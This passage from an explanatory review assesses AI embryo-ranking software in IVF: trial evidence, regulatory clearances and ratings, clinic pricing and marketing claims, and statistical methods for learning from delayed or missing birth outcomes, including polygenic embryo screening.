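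Frequent updates do not remove the need for trials either. A company can show within weeks that a new version scores better on stored records, but VISA's planners expected a 5-point advantage based on similar records, and it did not appear. Version 2 may well select embryos better than its predecessor, but VISA's result is not evidence either way. A clinic that adopts version 2 relies on its similarity to the earlier version and on retrospective tests.

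## Use in clinics, regulation and professional guidance

Clinics began using embryo-ranking software before results from the large trials were available. Regulators allowed the products to be sold based on evidence about embryo development or early pregnancy. Bodies that advise patients and doctors have asked for evidence about births, and so far they have found no benefit.

### How many professionals use AI

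The share of IVF professionals worldwide who use AI rose from 24.8% in 2022 to 53.2% in 2025, according to survey figures cited by Chang. About 84% of the 2025 respondents thought they were likely to invest in AI within five years.

These figures cover any use of AI in fertility care, so a doctor who uses software to set hormone doses counts as a user even if the clinic's embryologists still grade embryos by eye. The surveys counted people rather than clinics or transfers, and professionals interested in AI may be more likely to answer. The figures suggest that use is growing, but they do not measure how many embryos are now ranked by software.

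Companies' own figures on use are vaguer. Femtech Insider reports that clinics in Europe, Canada and the Asia-Pacific region had used the Israeli company Fairtility's technology with tens of thousands of patients by 2025. British clinics are increasingly adopting AI, according to 2026 papers for the HFEA's Scientific and Clinical Advances Advisory Committee (SCAAC).

### The UK before-and-after study

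Six university-affiliated clinics in the UK compared their results before and after they started using iDAScore. The study, *Artificial Intelligence in Embryo Selection*, enrolled 1,187 patients who had a single blastocyst transferred between January 2023 and March 2024. Embryologists chose embryos by appearance for six months, and the clinics then used version 1 of iDAScore, the version that VISA tested, for another six months.

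The clinical pregnancy rate was 38.1% in the first period (223 of 585 patients) and 45.7% in the second (268 of 587). After adjusting for the woman's age, her weight, the cause of infertility and a hormone that reflects how many eggs remain, the researchers found that the odds of pregnancy were 1.40 times as high with the software (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.77). They concluded that AI significantly improves pregnancy rates.

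The design cannot support that conclusion, because anything else that changed between the two periods could also have raised the rate. A clinic might have hired a more skilled embryologist or switched to a better culture medium, and the adjustment covers only four patient characteristics, not laboratory changes. iDAScore also needs time-lapse video, so a clinic that installed time-lapse incubators for the second period would have changed the conditions in which its embryos grew as well as its selection method. If clinics try new software after a run of poor results, their results will probably improve even if the software has no effect.

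The confidence interval does not account for such changes. It assumes the patients are independent, although they came from only six clinics. On that assumption, the raw difference of 7.6 percentage points has a margin of error of 5.6 points. If the clinics were equal in size and each one's underlying pregnancy rate varied between half-years with a standard deviation of 5 points, the margin would be about 8 points, and the result would be compatible with no effect.

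VISA, a randomized comparison, gives further reason to doubt the reported gain. Its pregnancy rate was 1.7 points lower with the same version of the software than with embryologists. Chance alone would produce a gap this wide between the two studies' results only about 3% of the time. The software and the embryologists agreed about two-thirds of the time in VISA. If they agreed as often in the six clinics, the software would have had to raise the pregnancy rate by about 22 points among the other third of patients to produce the reported gain.

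The clinics could have learned more by switching to the software on different dates, in random order. They could then have compared pregnancy rates at clinics using the software with those at clinics still grading embryos by eye in the same months.

### What American clearance required

A company that wants to sell embryo-ranking software in the United States can get FDA clearance by showing that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. For both recent clearances, the older product was a version of Eeva, the day-three test that later failed to raise pregnancy rates in the Dutch trial.

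When Eeva's maker applied to the FDA in 2012, no comparable device existed, so the FDA created a new device category. The rule for this category, reproduced in Innolitics' *CHLOE BLAST*, requires clinical tests of how well a device can "predict embryo development" but does not mention pregnancy or birth. The main part of Eeva's study had 54 patients and measured whether embryos became blastocysts. According to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Eeva™ System*, the test's value for predicting implantation and live birth "has not been evaluated".

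The FDA cleared Fairtility's CHLOE Blast on 15 August 2025. Fairtility announced the decision in September and called it the first machine learning software for embryo assessment to be cleared. CHLOE Blast analyses video up to day three and estimates whether an embryo will become a blastocyst by day five.

The clearance study used videos of 703 embryos from 59 women treated at three American clinics. Five embryologists predicted which embryos would become blastocysts, using the day-three grades and the mother's age. After a two-week break, they repeated the task with the CHLOE score as well. The study did not affect the patients' treatment.

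Among embryos that looked good or fair on day three, the score helped the embryologists recognize 44% of those that would stop developing, compared with 25% without it. They also wrongly predicted that 15% of the embryos that became blastocysts would stop developing, compared with 11% without the score.

The study's main test required only that embryologists' predictions made with the score be better than chance, meaning an odds ratio above 1. The odds ratio was 5.67 with the score and 3.77 without it, so the embryologists would have passed without the software. The improvement from 3.77 to 5.67 is better evidence for the product than passing the test.

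The software's AUC fell when easily predicted failures were left out, as it did in the tests on stored records. Innolitics reports an AUC of 0.88 for all embryos, 0.81 for normally fertilized ones and 0.74 for those that looked good or fair.

A clinic that grows its embryos to day five can see which ones become blastocysts. CHLOE Blast's clearance is therefore relevant to clinics that transfer on day three, but it is not evidence that the tool can help choose among several blastocysts.

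Alife's Embryo Predict, which the FDA cleared on 15 May 2026, ranks blastocysts. Alife supplied heartbeat results from the LOTUS trial, a more relevant outcome than the rule requires. However, the trial showed only noninferiority, with a wide margin. The FDA file describes the score as extra information for the embryologist and "not a direct prediction of clinical pregnancy". It also states that the results may not reflect performance in community clinics, because Alife had not evaluated the software with embryologists of varied experience.

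### European marking and the British rating

Embryo Predict reached the European market first. Alife Health (2025) announced in October 2025 that the software had received a CE mark, which certifies that a product meets the European Union's safety and performance rules for medical devices. The manufacturer has to show that the product is safe and does what the manufacturer claims, but the rules do not specify a particular outcome for embryo software.

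Chang lists CHLOE Blast, iDAScore version 2 and KIDScore D5 among the other products with a CE mark. Software can score embryos as described without raising pregnancy rates, so the disappointing trials of iDAScore version 1 and KIDScore D5 are compatible with a CE mark.

In Britain, the medicines regulator oversees embryo selection software as a medical device, while the HFEA oversees the clinics that use it. The HFEA also rates "add-ons", extras that clinics offer on top of standard treatment. For each one, it asks whether good studies show that the add-on makes patients more likely to have a baby.

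The HFEA's *Time-lapse imaging and incubation* gives time-lapse incubators a black rating, whether an embryologist or an algorithm analyses the video. Black means that, on balance, moderate- or high-quality evidence shows no effect. The HFEA rates add-ons grey when there is too little good evidence to judge them.

The black rating explicitly includes artificial intelligence, but the evidence behind it came from older products. The HFEA last reviewed its ratings in July 2023, before results from VISA or LOTUS were available. It relied on five studies. Four tested embryo selection and, according to NICE, used Eeva, KIDScore or Geri Assess, another time-lapse scoring system. A grey rating would have been more accurate for deep learning software at the time.

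The HFEA's advisers discussed VISA in October 2024, but without an independent statistical review of it like those the earlier studies received. VISA does not support a better rating. The HFEA reviews its ratings every five years, so the next full review is due in 2028.

The rating also has limits that a patient could miss. The HFEA considered only fresh transfers and did not assess whether time-lapse imaging shortens the time to pregnancy. The rating is for time-lapse incubators, so it does not cover Embryo Predict, which scores pictures from an ordinary microscope. Femtech Insider reports that Embryo Predict is already on sale in the UK.

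NICE, which writes guidance for the English health service, named live birth and clinical pregnancy as the main outcomes for its review of time-lapse selection. It relied mostly on the HFEA's evidence instead of conducting a new search. NICE published the final guideline, *Fertility problems*, in March 2026. Its *Information for the public* tells patients that clinics will be asked to avoid some add-ons.

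### What the professional societies advise

The HFEA and British professional and patient bodies agreed in 2023 that clinics should offer treatments without strong evidence of safety or effectiveness only as part of research, and that patients should not pay extra to take part. ESHRE, the European society, endorses this statement in its *Treatment add-ons*.

In its 2026 opinion, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) calls for randomized trials "or alternative methods" before clinics adopt AI, and for more studies of live birth, time, safety, errors and cost before use becomes widespread. ASRM considers the present advantages of AI grading to be "purely" in laboratory workflow, and warns that clinics may advertise unproven benefits to gain a commercial advantage.

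The same opinion correctly reports that VISA did not demonstrate noninferiority, but then wrongly adds that the trial "showed no harm" from AI selection. The trial's results do not rule out a loss of nearly 8 pregnancies per 100 patients. A clinic director who read only the claim of no harm could conclude that the software is safe to adopt for its convenience.

| Body | Subject | Outcome considered | Decision or advice |
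|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, 2012 application | Eeva | Embryo becomes a blastocyst | Allowed on the market |
| FDA, 2025 | CHLOE Blast | Embryo becomes a blastocyst | Cleared as an aid on day three |
| FDA, 2026 | Embryo Predict | Heartbeat at six to eight weeks | Cleared as an aid for ranking blastocysts |
| European marking | Embryo Predict, CHLOE Blast, iDAScore, KIDScore | No outcome prescribed | Allowed on the market |
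| HFEA | Time-lapse imaging, with or without AI | Having a baby | Rated as having no effect |
| ASRM | AI in the IVF laboratory | Live birth, time, safety, errors and cost | Caution until better studies exist |

Chang notes that no regulator has cleared embryo-selection software based on live births. A clinic can therefore truthfully advertise a product as cleared or certified even if nobody has shown that it leads to more live births.

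### Prices and claims in Britain and the Netherlands

In *A paradigm shift in fertility care?* (2026), Van Blarikom and Perrotta compare how clinic websites, newspapers and professional publications in Britain and the Netherlands present AI in IVF. Van Blarikom summarizes the paper for King's Global Affairs.

Dutch basic insurance covers the first three IVF cycles for each ongoing pregnancy, at capped prices. Insured care must be proven effective, and clinics may not charge patients for unproven add-ons. In Britain, patients paid privately for about three-quarters of cycles in 2023. Prices there are unregulated, and a cycle costs around £12,000, according to one survey.

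Most Dutch clinics are cautious about AI, and many refer patients to the Dutch trial of Eeva. Van Blarikom and Perrotta point out that caution also serves these clinics' interests, because about 2,000 patients a year already go abroad seeking better odds. A few clinics that belong to a multinational fertility group are the exception. They complain that Dutch rules are inflexible, and they describe AI much as British clinics do.

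British clinics more often present AI as a move from slow, expensive trials to care based on data. Van Blarikom and Perrotta argue that this makes a clinic's own figures the standard of proof in place of independent trials. One British group charges £995 a cycle for an AI tool it developed. The group's own staff produced the supporting studies, which are retrospective and show only a marginal gain.

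By a rough calculation, the £995 tool would have to raise the birth rate by about 2.5 percentage points to be worth its price. If a £12,000 cycle gives a 30% chance of a baby, patients spend about £40,000 per birth, and £995 is about 2.5% of that. VISA tested a different product, but its results made a gain of more than about 2 points unlikely. The HFEA suggests that patients consider whether their money would be better spent on further cycles than on unproven add-ons.

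Publicity often makes the evidence sound stronger than it is. Van Blarikom and Perrotta found no support for a claim in *The Times* that choosing embryos with AI could increase patients' chances of a healthy pregnancy by up to 30%. Gullapalli (2025) wrote in *Alife Health's AI embryo selection tool gains CE mark* that Embryo Predict ranks embryos by their potential to produce a clinical pregnancy, but the FDA file describes the tool's score more cautiously.

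Femtech Insider reports that specialists disagreed about the best embryo in 34.6% of cases, and attributes the finding to "published research". The same figure appears in the FDA file as a result of ROVER, Alife's own reader study.

The HFEA's main remedy is to inform patients, but the information does not always reach them. Most British clinic websites in Van Blarikom and Perrotta's sample still showed an older, more favourable rating for time-lapse imaging after the HFEA had lowered it. NICE's *Fertility clinics must end unproven treatments* cites a report in which only 37% of patients said their clinic had explained the risks of add-ons.

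Van Blarikom and Perrotta also doubt that accurate information would be enough. Patients may pay for add-ons because they are hopeful, or because they fear later wondering whether one would have helped. One British clinic suggests that buying an add-on might itself help by giving patients a sense of control.

### Saving time in the laboratory

The best-supported reason to adopt the software is that it saves work. In VISA, iDAScore cut the average ranking time from 208 to 21 seconds. ASRM adds that staff could grade embryos at a convenient time instead of fitting the task around the embryos' development. If the software did the routine grading, embryologists would have more time for delicate work such as injecting eggs and freezing embryos.

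Consistency is a second advantage. The software's scores do not depend on who is on duty, while the five embryologists in ROVER disagreed about the best embryo in 43.9% of the simulated cohorts with three or more embryos. In another 5.7% of all cohorts, they could not separate the leading embryos by grade and in effect chose at random, whereas a continuous score can break such ties.

It is less certain whether the software breaks ties well. Among the 72 tied cohorts, the software's choices had led to a fetal heartbeat in 56.9% of cases and the embryologists' choices in 50.0%, a difference of five pregnancies that could be due to chance.

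How much time a clinic saves depends on how it is allowed to use the software. In VISA, iDAScore replaced the embryologist's judgment. The American clearances for CHLOE Blast and Embryo Predict require the embryologist to assess the embryos first, so the software adds a step and the clinic loses most of the saving that VISA measured. In the Dutch trial, embryologists used Eeva alongside their own grading, which took more laboratory time.

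Van Blarikom and Perrotta ask why patients should pay if the main benefit is to the laboratory. The amounts involved make this a strong objection. If an hour of an embryologist's time costs a clinic £100, the 187 seconds saved in VISA would be worth about £5 per patient or, if the times are per embryo, about £31 for a patient with six embryos. The £995 charge is for a different tool, but no plausible saving in grading time would be worth nearly that much.

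Clinics and manufacturers build their datasets from time-lapse videos of patients' embryos, then sell the resulting algorithms back to patients.

A clinic could answer the objection by covering the cost of the software, as it does for microscopes, or by passing the savings on to patients through lower prices. Patients would still bear the risk that the software selects embryos slightly less well than an embryologist, which the VISA trial could not rule out.

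## Methods for learning from late or missing outcomes

Economists and online advertisers also have to make decisions before they know the outcomes they care about, and they have developed statistical methods for doing so. Late and missing outcomes need different methods, because a clinic can learn whether a pregnancy led to a birth by waiting nine months, but it can never learn what a discarded embryo would have become.

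### The surrogate index

A trial that counts only heartbeats ignores other early information, such as the hormone level two weeks after transfer or the size of the fetus on the scan. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early signals into one estimate of a late effect. In an IVF trial, the method would have three steps:

1. From older records, estimate the chance of birth for each combination of early signals and patient characteristics. This estimated chance is the surrogate index.
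2. Calculate the index for every patient in the new trial.
3. Subtract the embryologist group's average index from the software group's. The difference is the estimated effect on births.

The method rests on three assumptions. First, assignment to the two groups must be random or fully explained by patients' recorded characteristics. Second, the treatment must affect births only through the early signals, which is Prentice's condition. Third, the signals must predict births equally well in the old records and the new trial, which might not be true if the laboratory changed its methods in between. Randomization satisfies the first assumption. Athey and colleagues note that nobody can test the second while the trial's final outcomes are unknown.

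"The Surrogate Index" tests the method on a Californian job-training program. It treats the long-term results from one site, Riverside, as unknown and uses three other sites as the older records. Six quarters of data were enough to come close to the program's real effect over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the nine-year results themselves. The index is more precise because it leaves out later chance events. An IVF trial might gain precision in the same way, since miscarriages unrelated to the embryo add noise to a comparison of births.

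VISA's results show how the second assumption could fail. Across both groups, 88% of pregnancies with a heartbeat led to a recorded birth. The software group had 1.7 percentage points fewer heartbeats, so an index based on heartbeat alone would give an estimated shortfall of 1.5 points in births. The recorded shortfall was 3.8 points. Chance or missed births may explain the difference, but if the software favoured embryos whose pregnancies fail later, this index could not have detected it.

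Hidden causes that affect both the early signals and the outcome are another problem. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that they make the method overestimate long-term effects. For example, a healthy womb might raise both the hormone level and the chance of birth. In older records, births that were due to the womb would then seem to be due to the hormone level, and a selection method that raised hormone levels would look better than it was. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a way to account for such causes.

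Online companies have the most practical experience with these methods. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The participants agreed that short-run and long-run effects are seldom opposite. In one exception, Facebook weakened its filters against clickbait and similar content for some users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years. The participants expected any index built from ordinary records to be biased, though some had found such indices useful for decisions. They concluded that there is no substitute for a well-run long experiment.

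A surrogate index can also serve as a training target. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a policy that directly maximized revenue over one to six months did not detectably outperform the company's existing practice, but estimates from the index soon matched those based on actual revenue over 18 months. An embryo model could likewise learn from each pregnancy's predicted chance of live birth, instead of treating every pregnancy with a fetal heartbeat as a live birth.

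### Delayed-feedback models

Someone who clicks on an advertisement today may buy the product next week. If the advertiser labels every click without a purchase as a failure, recent clicks will look worse than they are. According to *Follow the Prophet* (2021), work on this problem began with a model by Chapelle, which estimates both whether a purchase will happen and how long it will take. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2018) gives the relation as:

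P(success seen by now) = P(success ever) × P(delay shorter than the time elapsed, given success)

Under this formula, the lack of a purchase an hour after a click is hardly evidence of failure, but after two months it is strong evidence.

After embryo transfers, failures become known before births. Suppose a clinic made 100 transfers three months ago, of which 65 have failed and 35 have led to ongoing pregnancies. A developer who uses only final results would add 65 failures and no successes to the training data. Advertisers have the opposite problem. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) points out that a click never becomes a certain failure, because a purchase could still follow.

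The simplest remedy for late outcomes is to leave out all transfers from the past year, including the failures. A delayed-feedback model would keep them and count each continuing pregnancy as perhaps 0.97 of a birth, since few losses occur after the third month. This makes the past year's data usable but doesn't help with older records.

The method is more useful when the target is cumulative live birth, because a patient may return for a frozen embryo years later. Suppose 60% of patients eventually have a baby from one egg retrieval, and 70% of those babies are born within 18 months. At 18 months, 42% of patients have a baby, and dividing by 0.70 gives the eventual 60%. But if a better ranking of embryos leads to earlier births, so that 80% of the babies are born within 18 months, 48% of patients will have a baby by then. The same correction now gives 69%, even though the eventual rate is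 still 60%, because it treats the earlier births as additional ones.

iDAScore's developers left frozen embryos out of their data. A delayed-feedback model would have to predict which patients will come back to use their frozen embryos in order to include them. Many never do, often because they have already had a child from an earlier embryo, so the outcomes of their remaining embryos are missing rather than late.

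### Stage-by-stage models

*Entire Space Multi-Task Model* (2018) splits an online sale into two steps, the click and the purchase. One network estimates the chance that a viewer clicks, and another estimates the chance that someone who clicks will buy. Multiplying the two estimates gives the chance of a sale. The networks share part of their structure, so the plentiful data on clicks help train the purchase network, for which data are scarce.

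*MTL-MHOL* (2026) notes that this works only if every purchase follows a click. The equivalent condition holds in IVF, because every live birth follows a fetal heartbeat. A stage-by-stage embryo model can learn about heartbeats from recent transfers and about later losses from older ones.

In the following example, a clinic has transferred 500 embryos of each of two visibly different types and knows the birth outcomes for the first 200 of each.

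| | Type E | Type F |
|---|---|---|
| Older transfers | 200 | 200 |
| Heartbeats among them | 90 | 80 |
| Births among them | 72 | 72 |
| Recent transfers, births not yet known | 300 | 300 |
| Heartbeats among them | 135 | 130 |
| Chance of heartbeat, from all 500 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Chance of birth given heartbeat, from older transfers | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Chance of birth | 0.36 | 0.378 |

A heartbeat model ranks type E first. A model trained only on known births ranks the two types equally, since each had 72 births from 200 transfers. The stage-by-stage model uses all the data and ranks type F first by 1.8 percentage points. With so few transfers, the margin of error on that difference is about 7 points, so the clinic would need many more records to be confident of the order.

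Modelling the embryologist's decision as a separate stage could also undo the distortion caused by labelling discarded embryos as failures. The model would separately estimate an embryo's chance of being transferred and its chance of producing a fetal heartbeat after transfer, then rank embryos only by their chance of a heartbeat. The heartbeat estimate would still be based only on transferred embryos.

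Amitai, Kan-Tor and colleagues (2022), in *Embryo classification beyond pregnancy*, built a model to predict whether a pregnancy would end in first-trimester miscarriage or birth. They had videos of about 70,000 embryos but could use only 464, of which 96 produced a pregnancy sac and then miscarried and 368 led to a birth. The usual timings of cell division did not distinguish the two groups, so the researchers tested 314 measurements and kept six, several of which describe the two small nuclei in the fertilized egg. The model had an AUC of 0.68 to 0.69.

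This suggests that early images contain some information about miscarriage, but choosing six measurements out of 314 with only 96 losses can easily pick up random patterns. Amitai and colleagues propose first choosing embryos by an implantation score, then rejecting those with a high risk of miscarriage. Multiplying the chance of implantation by the chance of avoiding miscarriage would be safer for a patient with few embryos, because it moves a risky embryo down the list without discarding it.

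The second stage also has to start from the outcome that the first stage predicts. This model starts from a pregnancy sac, so some of the pregnancy losses it includes happened before any heartbeat. Combining it with iDAScore, which predicts a heartbeat, would count those losses twice.

Chang thinks AI prediction of miscarriage is more than ten years from clinical use. Chang also cites a 2025 analysis that included 308 early miscarriages and reported an AUC of 0.836. Miscarriage risk rises steeply with the patient's age, so a high AUC across patients is weak evidence that a model can tell which of two sibling embryos is more likely to miscarry.

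### Learning from successes and unknowns

Positive-and-unlabelled learning uses known successes and cases that may be either successes or failures. The standard version assumes that every true success had the same chance of being known. Under this assumption, a model trained to separate the known successes from all other cases will still rank cases correctly.

Embryo records violate this assumption because embryologists transfer the embryos they like best. A model that ignored this would repeat the distortion caused by labelling discards as failures. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) uses a weaker assumption, which lets the chance that an outcome is known depend on recorded features. For example, the earlier embryos of types C and D got scores of 0.20 and 0.27 because embryologists transferred 50% and 90% of them,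 respectively. Dividing each score by its transfer rate gives the true chances, 0.40 and 0.30.

Nagaya and Ukita, in *Embryo grading from unreliable labels by positive-unlabeled classification with ranking*, applied the method to a different problem, using 643 embryo videos. They treated births as successes and all other results as unknown, because an embryo with abnormal chromosomes can look just like one that becomes a baby. Their model recognized 69% of the embryos that led to a birth, compared with 22% for an ordinary model.

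Much of that gain may come from predicting success more often. Nagaya and Ukita also report the F-measure, which combines the share of successes found with precision, the share of positive predictions that were right. The F-measure rose from 0.27 to 0.42, which implies that precision fell from about 35% to 30%. These figures do not show that the model ranks embryos better.

A developer can also guess the missing labels from an embryo's later development. Knittel, Warchol and colleagues (2026) did this in *EmbryoProfiler* with records of 47,336 embryos from a hospital in Tel Aviv. They trained a model on embryos filmed until day five to predict how far an embryo would develop, then used its predictions to label embryos without a known outcome. Those very likely to stop developing counted as failures, and those very likely to become expanded blastocysts counted as successes, but with only a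 twentieth of the normal weight.

These labels depend less on embryologists' opinions, but they mainly help identify embryos that would never have led to a birth. Among transferred embryos, about 22% of expanded blastocysts led to a birth, compared with about 20% of those one stage behind. The final model's AUC for live birth was 0.83 on a test set that included rejected embryos and 0.70 on transferred embryos alone. Its inputs include the mother's age, so even the lower figure may overstate how well it ranks sibling embryos.

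*Using Unlabeled Information of Embryo Siblings from the Same Cohort Cycle* uses information about a patient's untransferred embryos, without labelling them, to help predict whether the transferred one will implant. This can improve the prediction, but it helps less with ranking the patient's embryos, because they share most of that information.

### Weighting by the chance of transfer

*Embryo staging with weakly-supervised region selection and dynamically-decoded predictions* (2019) calls judging an embryo's viability an "off-policy" learning problem, because the records come from one decision rule and the developer wants to learn a different one. The standard correction weights each transferred embryo by the inverse of its chance of being transferred. An embryo with a 20% chance counts five times, once for itself and four times for similar embryos that were not transferred.

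Take the earlier 100 embryos that look alike in the images, half with a 40% chance of birth and half with 10%. Suppose the embryologist transfers 40 of the better fifty and 10 of the others. The expected number of births is 16 + 1 = 17, a rate of 34%, although the average for all 100 embryos is 25%. The better embryos had an 80% chance of transfer, so each counts 1.25 times, and each of the others counts five times:

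(16 × 1.25 + 1 × 5) ÷ (40 × 1.25 + 10 × 5) = 25%

This works only if the records show what the embryologist noticed, for example as a grade or a written remark. Otherwise, nobody can calculate the two transfer rates.

The method fails completely if the embryologist transfers none of the weaker fifty, because their weight would be one divided by zero and there would be no outcomes to weight. Very low transfer rates are almost as bad. If clinics transfer 1% of some type of embryo, each one transferred counts a hundred times, so a single lucky birth can dominate the estimate. Developers often cap the weights to prevent this, but a cap brings back part of the bias.

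*Large-scale Causal Approaches to Debiasing Post-click Conversion Rate Estimation with Multi-task Learning* (2019) applies such weights to online sales. It also describes a "doubly robust" version, which combines the weights with a model of the outcome and is correct if either the weights or the model is correct. Neither version can supply outcomes for a type of embryo that clinics never transfer.

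### Random choice between equally rated embryos

A clinic can create the missing data by randomly choosing which embryo to transfer first when an embryologist rates two equally. Each embryo then has a known 50% chance of being transferred first, so the weights are exact. Random choice also balances anything the embryologist saw but did not record. Ties are common when clinics rate embryos only by Gardner grade.

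The outcomes would also provide a fair test of the software. The higher-scoring embryo would be chosen at random in about half of the ties, and researchers could compare the birth rate in those ties with the rate in the others. If the true rates were 50% for higher-scoring embryos and 40% for lower-scoring ones, about 770 ties would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

A random choice is ethical only if there is no good reason to prefer one embryo. A patient whose embryologist thinks two embryos are equally good loses nothing if the choice is random, and she can still use the other embryo later. But a clinic could not ethically transfer a poor embryo ahead of a good one just to learn the outcome. Random choice therefore provides data about close decisions, where software might help most, but none about the embryos that clinics reject. The trials that transferred embryos without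 knowing their chromosome results were also defensible, because nobody yet knew how well those results predicted failure.

Clinics transfer some poor-quality embryos because the patient has no better ones. The outcomes are useful, but these patients are often older or produce few eggs, so the results may not apply to a poor-quality embryo from a patient with many good ones.

### Trials for software that keeps changing

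In VISA, the software and an embryologist each chose an embryo for every patient, and a random draw then decided which choice to use, according to Medical Xpress. Randomizing only patients for whom the two choices differed would reduce the number randomized from thousands to hundreds, as long as the researchers recorded both choices first.

The same records can help test a later version of the software. Suppose a trial randomizes 360 patients for whom version 1 and the embryologist disagree, and the company later runs version 2 on the stored images. Version 2 picks version 1's embryo for 200 patients, the embryologist's for 100, and a third embryo for 60. For the first 200, the trial already contains a fair comparison of version 2 with the embryologist, as long as the company did not train version 2 on those patients' data. A new trial would need to enroll only the kinds of patient for whom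 version 2 picks an embryo that neither version 1 nor the embryologist picked.

Researchers could also let the software change during a trial. They would set the update dates in advance, record which version each patient received, and compare her only with patients randomized in the same period. The overall result would measure the benefit of using whatever version the company currently sells. That average could hide the effect of one bad update, and each version might have too few patients to evaluate separately. Sigerson and colleagues list changing treatments among the unsolved problems of long-term evaluation.

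Linking trial records to a birth register would make it cheaper to follow patients to birth. It would also reduce uncertainty about the outcomes of patients a clinic cannot reach. That uncertainty affects the interpretation of VISA's later losses. Denmark and Sweden, where VISA had clinics, keep national birth registers. A register does not show which embryo became the child, so researchers would also need the clinic's transfer dates to separate IVF births from natural conceptions. Linkage cannot shorten the wait for a birth, but it could let researchers follow the children's health for years.

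### Cumulative live birth as the target

Cumulative live birth is a useful trial endpoint because it reflects births lost when a clinic discards usable embryos. It is less useful as a training label because it applies to a patient's whole cohort of embryos and does not show which one to transfer first.

Franco, Petersen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A robust clinical-laboratory AI model for predicting cumulative live birth* that any new selection technology should have to predict cumulative live birth better than their own model, which had an AUC of 0.90. Their model uses the patient's age, her hormone level, and the number and typical quality of her eggs and embryos. Nearly all of these inputs are the same for every embryo in a cohort, so a model that met this benchmark might still be unable to rank two sibling embryos. Even a perfect ranking tool could fail to meet it. They note that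 the Brazilian model MAIA, with an AUC of 0.65, falls below the benchmark, but MAIA was built for a different task, ranking embryos.

The 0.90 is also uncertain because it comes from 89 cycles at one clinic, and the study describes no separate test set. Franco and colleagues cite models based on 113,873 women in the British registry and 32,306 cycles in China, which scored between 0.68 and 0.82 on a comparable measure. The study included only patients who had used all the embryos from one retrieval, which leaves out those who had a baby early and kept the rest frozen.

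Researchers would make better use of live birth as an outcome by comparing two embryo-ranking methods on the share of patients who have a baby within a fixed time, along with the number of transfers and miscarriages. They would need to count every patient who started treatment, including those who stopped.

### Embryo rankings for adult disease

A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to estimate a person's inherited risk of a disease. Companies have offered such scores for embryos since 2019, according to *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy*. A child born after screening may not develop heart disease or diabetes for fifty years, if ever, so no clinic can wait to see whether its ranking of embryos worked.

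Developers can use data from adults instead, because a person's inherited DNA stays almost the same from embryo to old age. A blood sample from a sixty-year-old provides nearly the same genetic information that a laboratory would have found in the embryo, although nobody can obtain a day-five image of that embryo. Adult siblings are especially useful because they differ genetically for the same reason as embryos from one couple, and their outcomes are known.

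Lello, Raben and Hsu (2020), in *Sibling validation of polygenic risk scores and complex trait prediction*, tested 26 scores on tens of thousands of siblings in a British health database. The scores kept most of their predictive power in comparisons between siblings rather than strangers, so they probably don't work mainly by detecting differences in ancestry or upbringing between families. Some of the work came from Genomic Prediction, which sells embryo tests.

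The scores of one couple's embryos also differ enough to rank them. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* explains that the variance among these embryos can be half the variance in the whole population, which makes the standard deviation about 71% as large.

The benefit of polygenic scores depends on how clinics use them. *Utility of polygenic embryo screening* models disease as a hidden tendency that causes illness once it passes a threshold. Rejecting only embryos with very high scores lowers risk only a little, since few embryos have such scores. Choosing the embryo with the lowest score can substantially reduce relative risk if the couple has enough viable embryos. *Preimplantation Genetic Testing for Polygenic Disease Relative Risk Reduction* cites an earlier test on adult siblings in which selection reduced type 1 diabetes by 45 to 72% compared with random choice. Its own analysis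 of 11,883 sibling pairs found that selection lowered the risks of diabetes, cancer and heart disease at the same time.

Relative reductions can make a small benefit look large. If a disease affects 1% of people, halving the risk prevents one case per 200 births.

Studies of adult siblings cannot show how well the scores will work for children born now. The adults grew up with different diets, infections and medical treatments, so the comparison relies on the same assumption as the surrogate index, that patterns in old records still hold. A score developed in one population may also be less accurate in another. And since a variant can affect several traits, selecting embryos to avoid one disease might raise the risk of something nobody measured.

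Adult siblings have also all survived to adulthood, so their records contain no information on whether an embryo with a low disease score is more or less likely to implant. This matters because ranking embryos by polygenic score can conflict with ranking them by chance of live birth. The earlier patient's two embryos have chances of birth of 0.5 and 0.3. Suppose the weaker one has a 0.7% risk of a disease and the stronger one has a 1% risk. Transferring the weaker embryo first would require 20 more transfers per 100 such patients. It would lower the average child's risk by only about 0.07 percentage points, because many of the babies would still come from the stronger embryo. Preventing one case of the disease would therefore take about 440 extra transfers.
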